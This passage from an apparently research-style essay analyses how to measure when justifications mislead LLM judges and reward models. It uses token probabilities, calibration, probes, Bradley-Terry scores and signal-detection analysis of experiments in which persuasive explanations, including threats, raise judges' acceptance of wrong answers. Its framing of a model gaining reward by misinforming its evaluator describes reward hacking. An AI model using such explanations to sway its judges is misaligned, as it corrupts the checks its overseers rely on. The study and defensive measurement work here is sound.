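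The differences near the extremes do carry some information, however. When Qwen2.5, another of the judges, assessed its own solutions to grade-school problems, its yes-or-no verdicts ranked answers little better than chance, at 0.58, while the underlying probabilities reached 0.87. Rounding the probabilities to verdicts therefore lost much of the information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

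### Prior and posterior prompts

To measure a justification's effect on the judge, the investigator runs the judge twice, in separate conversations so that it cannot see its first verdict and stick to it. The prior prompt contains the question and the answer, and the posterior prompt adds the justification. Both prompts use the same instructions and closing request.

The prior prompt has to include the answer, because the state is whether that answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, the investigator can instead show the judge the question alone, read a probability for each option, and treat the choice and its justification together as the message.

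Removing the justification may make the answer look careless, and the judge may mark it down for that. The prior would then be too low, and the shift would exaggerate the effect of the justification's content. A third prompt can check for this by replacing the justification with neutral text of about the same length, such as a restatement of the question. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer 0.40 when it stands alone, 0.50 with neutral text and 0.75 with the real justification. Of the 1.26 bits lost, 0.26 came from adding any text at all and 1.00 from the justification's content.

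### Judges that reason first

Many judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, so the probability of the verdict token depends on a conclusion already in the text. If the reasoning ends with "so the third step is wrong", the probability of "no" will be close to 1, even if the same model would have missed the error on another run. The verdict token's probability reflects one reasoning trace, and no single token gives the judge's overall credence.

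The nearest equivalent is an average over the traces the judge might have written:

$$\bar{p}(x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\, p(\text{yes} \mid x, t) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\text{yes} \mid x, t_i)$$

*P(t | x)* is the probability that the judge writes trace *t* when given prompt *x*. There are too many possible traces to list, so the investigator samples *N* of them and averages their verdict probabilities. Suppose four traces end with verdict probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.04, because only the fourth found the error. The average is 0.745, which is not close to any of the four.

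Four traces are far too few. The standard error of that average is about 0.24, so a second batch could easily give 0.5 or 0.95. For a shift of 0.05 between a prior and a posterior in this range to equal two standard errors, an investigator would need about 600 runs of each prompt. Researchers who average over many questions need fewer runs per prompt, but a claim about a single justification requires many.

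However, the investigator hardly needs the token probabilities. When nearly every trace ends with a probability close to 0 or 1, the fraction of yes verdicts is almost the same as the average probability (three yeses out of four gives 0.75). An investigator can therefore get this reading from any judge whose runs vary, even if the developer shows only the text.

The right way to average also depends on who the receiver is. If the answer in the example is wrong, the averaged credence of 0.745 has a log score of −1.97. Scoring each trace separately and then averaging gives −4.35, because three of the four traces were almost certain of the wrong answer. If a developer rewards a model using one trace per answer, the receiver is a trace drawn at random, and its expected score is −4.35. If the developer pools many traces for each reward, −1.97 is the better figure.

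### Which leading models show token probabilities

The strongest commercial models in late 2026 generally reason before they answer, and the companies that make them have mostly stopped showing token probabilities. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to drop requests for these probabilities unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can do that with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, they can't turn reasoning off in the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol either, and the interface does not show the reasoning itself.

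Requests for log probabilities may fail even where they are permitted. In a forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported that, with reasoning off, requests for the top 20 tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

Google has also withdrawn token probabilities from some newer Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini models in July 2025. A later post on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that requests for them had worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until the interface began refusing them. When J_Kvt asked on the same forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply was that the change was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return the probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5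 Flash, but *Google Vertex*, a documentation page for the model-testing tool Promptfoo, gives October 20, 2026 as that model's retirement date on Google's cloud platform. The page also notes that Gemini 4 rejects minimal thinking and any thinking budget, including zero. A token probability from Gemini 4 would therefore depend on the single reasoning trace that preceded it.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that the OpenAI-style interface for Claude models ignores requests for token probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty. Promptfoo notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 also reason on every request.

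An investigator who wants the full distribution therefore has to run an open-weight model, as Gulati and Wunder did. GPT-6 Sol or Luna with reasoning off is a partial substitute. With the strongest judges, the investigator can either count verdicts over many runs or ask the judge to state a probability.

### Stated numbers and calibration

An elicited probability is the number a judge gives when asked, for example, "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" Any model can supply one. Calibration is one way to compare it with a token probability. A receiver is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8 are correct.

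Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested both kinds of reading on 490 pairs of answers. The state was whether answer A was better than answer B, according to the benchmark's reference scores. For the token reading, Landesberg compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B". For the elicited reading, Landesberg asked the judge, "What is the probability that A is better than B?" Landesberg then sorted each set of readings into five bins and compared the average reading in each bin with how often A was better.

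| Bin | Elicited: average reading | Elicited: A was better | Token: average reading | Token: A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The mean error across the bins was 0.12 for elicited probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probabilities implied 98% confidence in A, A was better only 61% of the time. The token probabilities were also less informative. From the lowest bin to the highest, the rate at which A was better rose by only 0.30 for token probabilities, compared with 0.64 for elicited ones.

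The two averages count every bin equally, regardless of how many pairs it contains. Most token readings fell in the top and bottom bins, where the errors were 0.37 and 0.29, so the error for a typical pair was probably above 0.27. The middle token bins must hold few pairs, so their figures are rough. The test also concerned which of two answers was better, which is partly a matter of taste. A judge might do better or worse at judging whether an answer is true.

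Gulati and Wunder's results suggest that token probabilities are overconfident about correctness too. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 got about half the problems wrong, and 68% of its verdict probabilities for its own solutions were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. If those extreme probabilities had been well calibrated, the model would have rated a random correct solution above a random wrong one about 93% of the time, even if it had guessed on the rest. It did so only 70% of the time.

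Landesberg's explanation is that a model forced to reply with a single letter commits to a choice and then reports its confidence in that choice, whereas a model asked for a probability considers its uncertainty. That is plausible, but the comparison does not test it. A simpler explanation is that a verdict probability is the chance that the judge will say yes. A person who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right, and who must reply yes or no, will say yes every time. A judge trained to pick the better answer decisively could do the same, and its verdict probability would be close to 1 while its credence that the answer is right was 0.7.

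Stated numbers are coarse, though. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same question got the same score about two-thirds of the time. The judge could often still tell tied answers apart when asked directly which was better. On 3,662 tied pairs where the reference favored one answer, it picked one 97.9% of the time and chose correctly in 78.5% of cases. Likewise, if a judge states probabilities in steps of five points, an investigator would miss any smaller shift unless they averaged over many questions.

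With enough answers of known correctness, an investigator can rescale a judge's readings to match the observed rates, so that 0.98 becomes 0.61. The rescaled number is what an informed outsider should believe after seeing the judge's reading, not the judge's own credence. If the judge assigns rewards based on its raw reading, the rescaled number understates how much a wrong answer at 0.98 has deceived it.

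### Wording, order and Bayes' rule

Calibration concerns accuracy, and a receiver can have real but inaccurate credences. It is harder to say that a judge has a single credence to read if its probability changes when only the form of the question changes. The formula for the verdict probability hides part of this problem because it makes yes and no sum to one within a single prompt, but it doesn't make the judge's answers to opposite questions consistent. For example, a judge might give yes a probability of 0.70 when asked "Is this answer correct?" and 0.45 when asked "Is this answer incorrect?", which sum to 1.15 instead of 1.

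Purushothama and colleagues tested this kind of agreement with first-token probabilities, putting each of 138 insurance scenarios to the models in nine forms. Some forms asked whether a person was covered, some whether the person was not covered, and some whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. Two forms listed the same options in opposite orders. Small changes in format could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' judgments were at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people who had answered similar questions. The scenarios depended on how people ordinarily understand a word such as "accessory", which Purushothama and colleagues treat as partly subjective. Models' answers may be more stable on questions with a clear right answer.

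A judge's verdict can also depend on the order in which it reads two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders and counted how often the second verdict failed to mirror the first. The rate was 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Some of these conflicts could be chance, because a judge that picks at random when undecided will often contradict itself. But if order had no effect on a judge's probabilities, independent verdicts would conflict at most two-thirds of the time, which is the rate for a judge that picks A, B or a tie with equal probability. Llama's rate is above that limit, so order must have affected its verdicts. The other two rates are low enough that chance could explain them.

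Feng and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a hard set, where one model had written all six answers to each question. Both gave inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. Human raters did no better, with about a third of their comparisons on complex tasks inconsistent. If inconsistency on close calls meant that a judge had no credences, the raters would have none either. Measuring verdict probabilities with the answers in both orders would help separate small failures from large ones, since a shift from 0.52 to 0.48 is a much smaller failure than a shift from 0.95 to 0.10, although both reverse the verdict.

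A biased reading distorts the size of a shift more than its direction. Suppose one wording of the prompt triples the odds of yes, whatever the judge reads. A prior of 0.40 then appears as 0.67, and a posterior of 0.75 as 0.90. The shift is still toward the wrong answer, but the loss grows from 1.26 bits to 1.74. Investigators can average over several wordings and, for pairs, over both orders. A shift no larger than the spread across wordings means little.

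A credence in the full sense should also change by Bayes' rule when the receiver reads a message. Purushothama and colleagues and Feng and colleagues compared answers to equivalent questions, so neither study tests this. One could test it by asking the judge how often correct answers, and how often wrong ones, contain the line "I have verified each step". If its estimates are 20% and 5%, and its prior that an answer is correct is 0.5, that probability should rise to 0.8 after it reads the line. If the probability rises to 0.95 instead, the judge's update does not match its own estimates.

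A second test uses the fact that, under Bayes' rule, a receiver cannot expect a message to move its credence in a particular direction. The investigator tells the judge that a justification will follow, records its credence, and has it sample justifications it would expect to see for that answer. The judge's average credence after reading them should equal the recorded credence, apart from sampling error. If nearly every justification raises its credence, the judge is responding to the mere presence of an argument, which it should already have taken into account. A judge that fails either test can still have been misled, because the log score depends only on the two readings and the truth, but its loss should not be described as the deception of a rational receiver.

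### Reading the judge's activations

A model turns a prompt into large arrays of numbers, called activations, before it produces any token. Gulati and Wunder asked whether these contain information that the verdict leaves out. They ran each judge on the same prompt again and recorded the outputs of its attention heads (the components that move information between parts of the text) just before the verdict. Then they picked the 32 heads that best separated correct from wrong answers in a training set and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict correctness from their outputs.

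On new problems from the same set, a reviewer who could check only the 5% of answers with the lowest readings would find more of the errors using the probe than using the verdict probability. This held for all six pairings of model and problem set, with gains of 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. For Gemma 3 on grade-school problems, the reviewer would find 49% of the errors with the probe and 26% with the verdict probability.

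The probe lost its advantage when Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of problems and tested it on the other. The verdict probability then ranked answers better in five of the six cases. They had also changed the models' numerical precision and the length limit on solutions between the two sets, so the new problems may not be the only cause.

A deeper problem for measuring deception is that the probe is trained to predict whether the answer is correct, not what the judge believes. The two usually coincide, so ordinary training data cannot show which one the probe has learned, as Gulati and Wunder acknowledge. They differ when a judge is confident in a wrong answer, which is when it has been misled. A probe that tracked correctness perfectly would give every wrong answer a low probability, so it would never detect that a judge had been deceived.

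Another of their results shows that a detector can predict whether a solution is correct without measuring what the model believes. They trained a detector on seven surface features of the solutions, such as length and the number of digits, without using the model's activations. After training on grade-school problems, it ranked Llama's solutions to competition problems correctly 77% of the time, compared with 70% for Llama's own verdict probability. A probe could be picking up similar clues.

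Testing a probe would require answers on which the judge's view and the truth are known to differ. The investigator should also check that changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the verdict. Otherwise, the probe may be reading information in the model that the judge does not use.

### Exact readings and beliefs

Only the full next-token distribution gives an exact verdict probability. Running the same model on the same prompt again gives the same value, apart from small numerical differences. That value measures how likely the judge is to output "yes" to one wording of one question. A top-20 list gives upper and lower bounds on it, and an average over traces estimates it with sampling error. An elicited probability is generated text and may differ on the next run.

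Whether any of these counts as a belief depends partly on how strictly we define belief. For Skyrms, whose account also covers bacteria, a credence need only be a state that carries information and guides an act. A verdict probability meets that standard when a developer uses it directly as the reward, because raising the probability then raises the sender's reward. If the developer uses only the verdict, raising the probability from 0.98 to 0.999 changes almost nothing, and the 4.3 bits assigned to that change are an artifact of the scale.

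On the stricter notion, a belief is about the answer and does not change when the question is rephrased. By that standard, a single verdict probability is weak evidence of what the judge believes. An average over wordings, and over traces if the judge reasons, is better evidence, particularly if the judge's stated probabilities move the same way. When the two disagree, for instance because a justification raises the verdict probability from 0.60 to 0.97 while the stated probability stays at 0.65, the investigator has shown that the message changed what the judge would say, but not whether it changed what the judge believes.

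## Reading a probability from a reward model

A reward model gives each answer a single score, such as 2.1, with no units and no natural maximum. The score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same question. The two scores give a probability that people will prefer one answer to the other. The misinformation measure requires a credence about which answer is true, and converting a preference probability into that credence always requires an additional assumption.

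### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that a judge picks A over B equal to A's share of their combined strength. Lambert derives the version for language models by writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r*, which can be any number:

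$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.9, the difference is 1.2 and the model's probability that people prefer A is σ(1.2), or about 0.77. Training minimizes −log σ(*r* of the chosen answer − *r* of the rejected one), which is the negative log score for the model's prediction of which answer the person chose.

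The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.1 and 100.9 also give 0.77 and the same training loss, so training does not favor one level over another. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves that adding any quantity that depends only on the question leaves the loss and the ranking of that question's answers unchanged, so the level can also vary from question to question. A single score therefore does not give a probability. Applying the logistic function to 2.1 gives 0.89, but that is the chance of beating an answer that scores 0, and a score of 0 does not correspond to any particular quality.

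In practice, the levels carry some information about helpfulness. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open reward models on 378 questions, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30% of answers with the highest raw scores across all questions gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the average score of some other answers to the same question, which lowered the average rating of the kept answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33.

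However, on a second dataset, differences between questions accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, even though people's average ratings hardly varied from question to question. For five of the six models, a cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in half of the first dataset kept 46% to 60% of the answers in the second dataset. An investigator can't assume that a score of 2.1 means the same thing on two questions.

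The level cancels when the investigator compares two scores on the same question. Suppose a wrong answer scores 0.2 alone and 1.4 with a justification. The difference of 1.2 implies that people would prefer the justified version 77% of the time, but they may like explanations for reasons unrelated to whether they believe the answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example with replies to "What is the capital of Italy?" "Rome" scored highest. Adding the false remark that Rome is also known as The City of Love lowered the score, but so did adding the true remark that it is also known as The Eternal City. A lower score can therefore reflect an error or just a few unnecessary words.

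### Preferred and true

People can prefer one wrong answer to another, so a preference probability of 0.77 is compatible with both answers being false. Even when one answer is right, the preference probability can be far from any rater's credence that it is right. Suppose raters notice the error in a wrong answer 40% of the time and then choose the right one. Otherwise they judge by style, and the wrong answer wins 70% of the time because it reads better. They choose the right answer in 58% of cases (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3), so a perfectly calibrated reward model would output 0.58. But the raters who noticed the error are almost certain which answer is right, and the others may never have considered which answer was true.

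*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists the assumptions developers make when they treat such choices as data: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining people's choices recovers the true signal when they disagree. Reading a credence from the score also requires assuming that people prefer what they believe to be correct.

Some evidence supports this. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a person's rating of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their rating of its overall quality. But the same person gave both ratings, and a good style may have raised both. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reviews evidence that models of human preference rely too much on length, style and formatting.

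### A right and a wrong answer in the same style

The most direct remedy is to compare a right answer with a wrong one that matches it in everything else. Style then adds the same amount to both scores and cancels, so σ(*r* of the right answer − *r* of the wrong one) can be used as the credence in the right answer. For example, if the right answer scores 1.0 and the wrong one 0.2, the credence is 0.69. If a justification then raises the wrong answer's score to 1.4, the credence falls to 0.40, a loss of 0.78 bits. To keep the pair matched, the investigator should add neutral text as long as the justification to the right answer and check whether its score changes.

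Good pairs of right and wrong answers are hard to make. The chat portion of *RM-Bench* (2024) started with GPT-4o's answers to 519 questions and copies of those answers with errors inserted. Human annotators checked that each original was correct and that each copy contained an error, and only 183 pairs passed. Because each wrong answer is an edited copy of the right one, the styles match closely, but the errors are artificial.

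*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that mistakes models had made on their own were harder for reward models to mark down than errors inserted by editing. Edited pairs therefore probably understate how often ordinary mistakes mislead a reward model.

Natural wrong answers also differ from the correct answers in style. Some reward models give higher scores to text that resembles the output of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) attributes about 1% of the variance in reward rankings to this effect on average, and 4% to 16% for individual models. Taking both answers from the same language model should reduce the problem.

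Even if a reward model matched raters' choices perfectly, its preference probability would reflect their confidence in an answer only if they chose that answer with about the probability they give it of being right. Raters who are all 70% sure of an answer will all pick it, as a judge that must reply yes or no would, and the preference probability will be close to 1.

### A softmax over several answers

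With more than two candidate answers, the investigator can turn the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. This operation is called a softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Applying softmax to scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. With two answers, this formula is the Bradley-Terry model. With more, it is the Plackett-Luce model, which gives the chance that people would rank an answer first. An investigator who treats that as the chance that the answer is true must assume that exactly one answer on the list is correct. If all four answers were wrong, the formula would still give the top-scoring one 0.61.

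The result also depends on how the investigator draws up the list. If the best answer appears twice, perhaps in slightly different words, the scores are 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Each copy gets 0.38, so the credence in that answer rises from 0.61 to 0.76 only because it was listed twice. The investigator should therefore merge duplicates before computing the probabilities.

The scale of the scores also affects the probabilities. Doubling the four scores to 4, 2, 0 and 0 keeps their order but raises the top answer's probability from 0.61 to 0.85. Bradley-Terry training sets the scale by fitting people's choices between pairs of answers, but the fit may not hold for answers unlike those in the training data.

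### Training on correctness

Developers train an outcome reward model on single answers labeled right or wrong instead of on preferences between answers, and the logistic function of its output is the probability that the answer is right. The training loss is again the negative log score, now applied to whether the answer is right, so adding a constant to every output would increase the loss.

Lambert notes that some developers instead train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A little algebra shows what this loses. If the two answers' chances of being right are independent, the chance that A is the right one, given that exactly one is, equals σ of the difference between their log odds (the logarithm of the odds that each is right). Very different pairs can then look the same:

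| Question | Chance A is right | Chance B is right | Chance A is the right one, if exactly one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hard | 0.10 | 0.036 | 0.75 |

Moving from the easy question to the hard one subtracts the same constant from both log odds, so the pair probability stays at 0.75. A model trained only on pairs can learn the last column but not the other two.

Many outcome reward models output a probability after every token, so an investigator can see which sentence raised the model's credence. Developers often combine these probabilities into one score by taking their average, minimum or product. Measuring misinformation requires the final probability, because that is the model's credence after reading the whole answer. If the probability is 0.9 after each of two early tokens and 0.2 after the last, the average is 0.67, but the final credence is 0.2.

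Reading a probability from a reward model assumes that the answers being judged resemble those in the training data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, a related type that scores each step of a solution. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially for weaker answering models, because they were designed to give one estimate whichever model wrote the solution. Recalibration largely removed the bias. In signaling-game terms, the receiver's beliefs were suited to an average sender, but the actual sender was worse than average.

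Another drawback of using an outcome reward model for this purpose is that it learns from answer keys rather than people's choices, so there is less reason to expect it to make the mistakes raters make.

An investigator who already has a preference-trained model can instead fit a conversion from its scores to probabilities. Platt scaling uses answers of known correctness to choose *a* and *b* so that σ(*ar* + *b*) matches the observed rates as closely as possible. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, warns that the same score can correspond to different probabilities for a coding question and a creative writing prompt, and that the fit goes out of date as the language model changes during training.

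*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the reward model to output a probability for each point on a rating scale. This gives a distribution for a single answer, but the ratings describe quality, and a false answer can still be clear and useful.

### A calibration test on RewardBench 2

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (*Calibrated Preference Learning*, 2026) tested the softmax reading on *RewardBench 2*. They used all the Bradley-Terry models on the benchmark's leaderboard and the items with four answers, one marked as best. They pooled each model's probabilities for all the answers and, as Landesberg did for judges, compared them bin by bin with how often those answers were marked as best.

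Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a high leaderboard rank does not guarantee usable probabilities. Thies and colleagues also compared the calibration and accuracy rankings in each category. The two rankings were most closely related for safety and for spotting answers that miss the question, and least for math and for following precise instructions. They suggest that a small slip makes a math answer wrong, so a model's confidence follows correctness less closely there. If so, the scores are least reliable as credences on the questions where an investigator can most easily establish the truth.

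Several details limit what the test can show about deception:

- **The formula.** The paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the four, without exponentials. By that formula, adding 100 to every score would bring all four probabilities close to 0.25. This is presumably a slip in the notation, since the paper elsewhere exponentiates model outputs, but the errors would mean little if the calculation followed the printed version.
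- **The measure.** A model that gave every answer 0.25 would have no calibration error at all, because one answer in four is the marked one. The log score would expose it, at −2 bits per question.
- **The labels.** In the factual category, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the benchmark's developers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed. The "truth" there is what two LLM judges agreed on.

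### When raters disagree

When raters split evenly between two answers, a calibrated preference probability is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models come close to this on two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Based on a sample, the researchers attributed most of the disagreement to factors such as answer length or an ambiguous request. Errors in the answers played a part in 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

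The Bradley-Terry models gave similar score differences on disputed pairs and on pairs where raters agreed, even when Zhang and colleagues trained them on every rater's choice instead of the majority's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public model, gave its higher-scoring answer an average probability of 0.84 where people agreed on a winner and 0.76 where most of them called the pair a tie. This probability can't fall below 0.5 because it always refers to the higher-scoring answer, so the average on ties should be somewhat above 0.5, but 0.76 is much closer to 0.84 than to 0.5. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that the correlation between models' score differences and people's fell substantially on examples where annotators disagreed.

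Models that output a distribution of rewards are better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones. Those that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that a model of this type produced distributions with several peaks more often on answers that divided the raters. The peaks don't show why the raters were divided, because two groups with different tastes could produce the same distribution as two groups with different beliefs about the facts.

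### The score as payoff

Reward models are useful for studying functional deception, which requires that the sender benefit. When a developer trains a language model against a reward model, the score is the sender's payoff, so an investigator can measure the benefit exactly. The benefit of an answer is its score minus the language model's average score on that question. The arbitrary level of the scores doesn't matter, because adding 100 to every score leaves this difference unchanged. Developers often subtract a penalty when the language model drifts too far from its starting point, and the payoff is then the score minus the penalty.

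An LLM judge, by contrast, can directly estimate the probability that an answer is correct, though the doubts about wording and calibration still apply. But if the judge only evaluates finished models, a justification that raises its probability for a wrong answer misinforms it without giving the sender any benefit in training.

Taking the payoff from a reward model and the credence from an LLM judge doesn't fully solve the problem. An investigator might find that a justification raises the payoff and misinforms the judge, making its credence less accurate. This would not show that the payoff rose because the answer misleads, since the reward model may have responded to the formatting.

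The inference is simpler when one receiver supplies both the probability and the reward, as when a developer uses an LLM judge's confidence as the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) is a recent example. The justification that raised a judge's probability for a wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.75, a loss of 1.26 bits for the judge, would then also increase the sender's reward by 0.35.

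## Experiments that mislead automated judges

Most experiments on misleading automated judges record verdicts, so the judges' credences have to be inferred. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) uses the simplest design, in which a judge marks an answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0), first from the question and answer alone and then with the answering model's reasoning added. The paper measures the effect of the reasoning as the second verdict minus the first. If the reasoning raises the judge's credence in a wrong answer from 0.55 to 0.95, the difference is 0, because the verdict is yes both times. Over many answers, though, shifts in credence tend to change how often the verdict is yes.

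### The same answers with different explanations

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this rate for 14 judges that accept images as well as text. Their benchmark, JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), contains questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set and got 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges saw the image, the question and the answer, but no answer key. They chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the researchers counted the two "incorrect" labels as rejections.

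The researchers showed each answer alone and with several kinds of explanation. One was the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini had written while answering, and another was a plain justification it wrote afterwards. A third kind argued for the answer with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as citing experts or making threats. Two controls used generic text that said nothing specific, and reasoning borrowed from a different question. These are the average rejection rates:

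| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic text | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The three kinds of supporting explanation made the judges reject wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when shown alone, it accepted 36% to 39% with a supporting explanation, compared with 10% with generic text. But the judges' overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because they also rejected fewer right answers.

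On average, these judges could answer only 52% of the questions correctly, so Cai and colleagues added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges got 93% of these right on their own. After reading persuasive arguments, they rejected the wrong answers 77% of the time, down from 84%. Knowing the answer roughly halved the effect of the arguments.

### Signal detection theory

A judge might accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at telling them from right ones, or because it has become more lenient towards all answers. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the judge forms an impression of how wrong each answer is and rejects the answer if that impression exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that these impressions form two overlapping bell curves with the same spread, one for right answers and one for wrong answers.

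Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, describes the threshold, and a lower *c* means that the judge accepts more readily. If *W* is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and *R* the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$d' = z(W) - z(R) \qquad\qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W) + z(R)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Applied to the average rates for plain justifications, the formulas give:

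| | *z*(*W*) | *z*(*R*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| With plain justification | −0.533 | −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

The criterion moves 0.38 toward acceptance, while discriminability rises by less than 0.1. Cai and colleagues got nearly the same result when they calculated both quantities for each judge before averaging: the criterion shifted by 0.39 and discriminability rose by 0.04. The 95% interval for the rise in discriminability runs from −0.16 to +0.26, which is wide for judges that started at only about 0.5. The data clearly show greater leniency, but they do not rule out a moderate change in skill.

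### Which answers the shift misinforms on

Greater leniency makes a judge less accurate about wrong answers and more accurate about right ones. Its overall effect therefore depends on the share of answers that are wrong, *w*. For plain justifications, the change in the judges' accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$-12.7\,w + 10.7\,(1 - w)$$

The justifications raise the judges' accuracy by 6 points when 20% of the answers are wrong and lower it by 8 points when 80% are wrong. They have no net effect at 46%. Accuracy barely moved on JUPE's main set because 53% of its answers are wrong, which is not far above that point. On a benchmark with easier questions, and so fewer wrong answers, the same justifications could have improved accuracy.

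The log score, which measures the accuracy of a credence in bits, can give a different break-even point. Cai and colleagues also converted the four labels to numbers from 0 to 1. For six open-weight judges, a plain justification raised the average rating of wrong answers from 0.555 to 0.696 and that of right answers from 0.685 to 0.833. A judge with those credences would lose 0.55 bits on a wrong answer and gain 0.28 on a right one, so justifications would lower its average score if more than about 34% of answers were wrong. This is only an illustration, because the judges gave labels rather than probabilities, and counting "probably correct" as two-thirds is a convention.

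On JUPE's mix of answers, the same judge would lose about 0.16 bits on average, so its updates would not correctly reflect how the sender uses explanations. GPT-5.4 mini wrote fluent support for both right and wrong answers, so the presence of such support was not evidence of correctness, but the judges seem to have treated it as evidence.

### What moved the judges

In the controls, generic text moved the judges' criterion 0.08 toward rejection, and reasoning from another question moved it 0.95 in that direction. The judges therefore accepted an answer more readily only when the text supported that particular answer.

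Three language models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each of the 41 techniques added, and the ratings did not correlate with how much each technique reduced the judges' rejection of wrong answers. In one version of the test, threats lowered rejection by 15.2 points and dense factual detail lowered it by 14.4. An investigator who looks only for manipulative language would miss most of what misled these judges.

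The main results may understate the effect in practice, because the judges received the answer and explanation separately. When Cai and colleagues merged them into one response, as a chatbot would normally write it, explanations raised the six open-weight judges' ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23, compared with about 0.14 in the main test. Explanations still raised ratings by 0.08 to 0.14 when the judges were asked to reason before giving a verdict.

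Cai and colleagues also tried changing the instructions for ten judges shown persuasive arguments. Telling the judges to be conservative raised their rejection of wrong answers from 24.4% to 30.4%, compared with 40.2% when they saw no explanation. The instruction also made them reject more right answers, and it undid only about a third of the shift in the criterion. Warning them that the explanation might be biased or persuasive changed little.

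### Differences between judges

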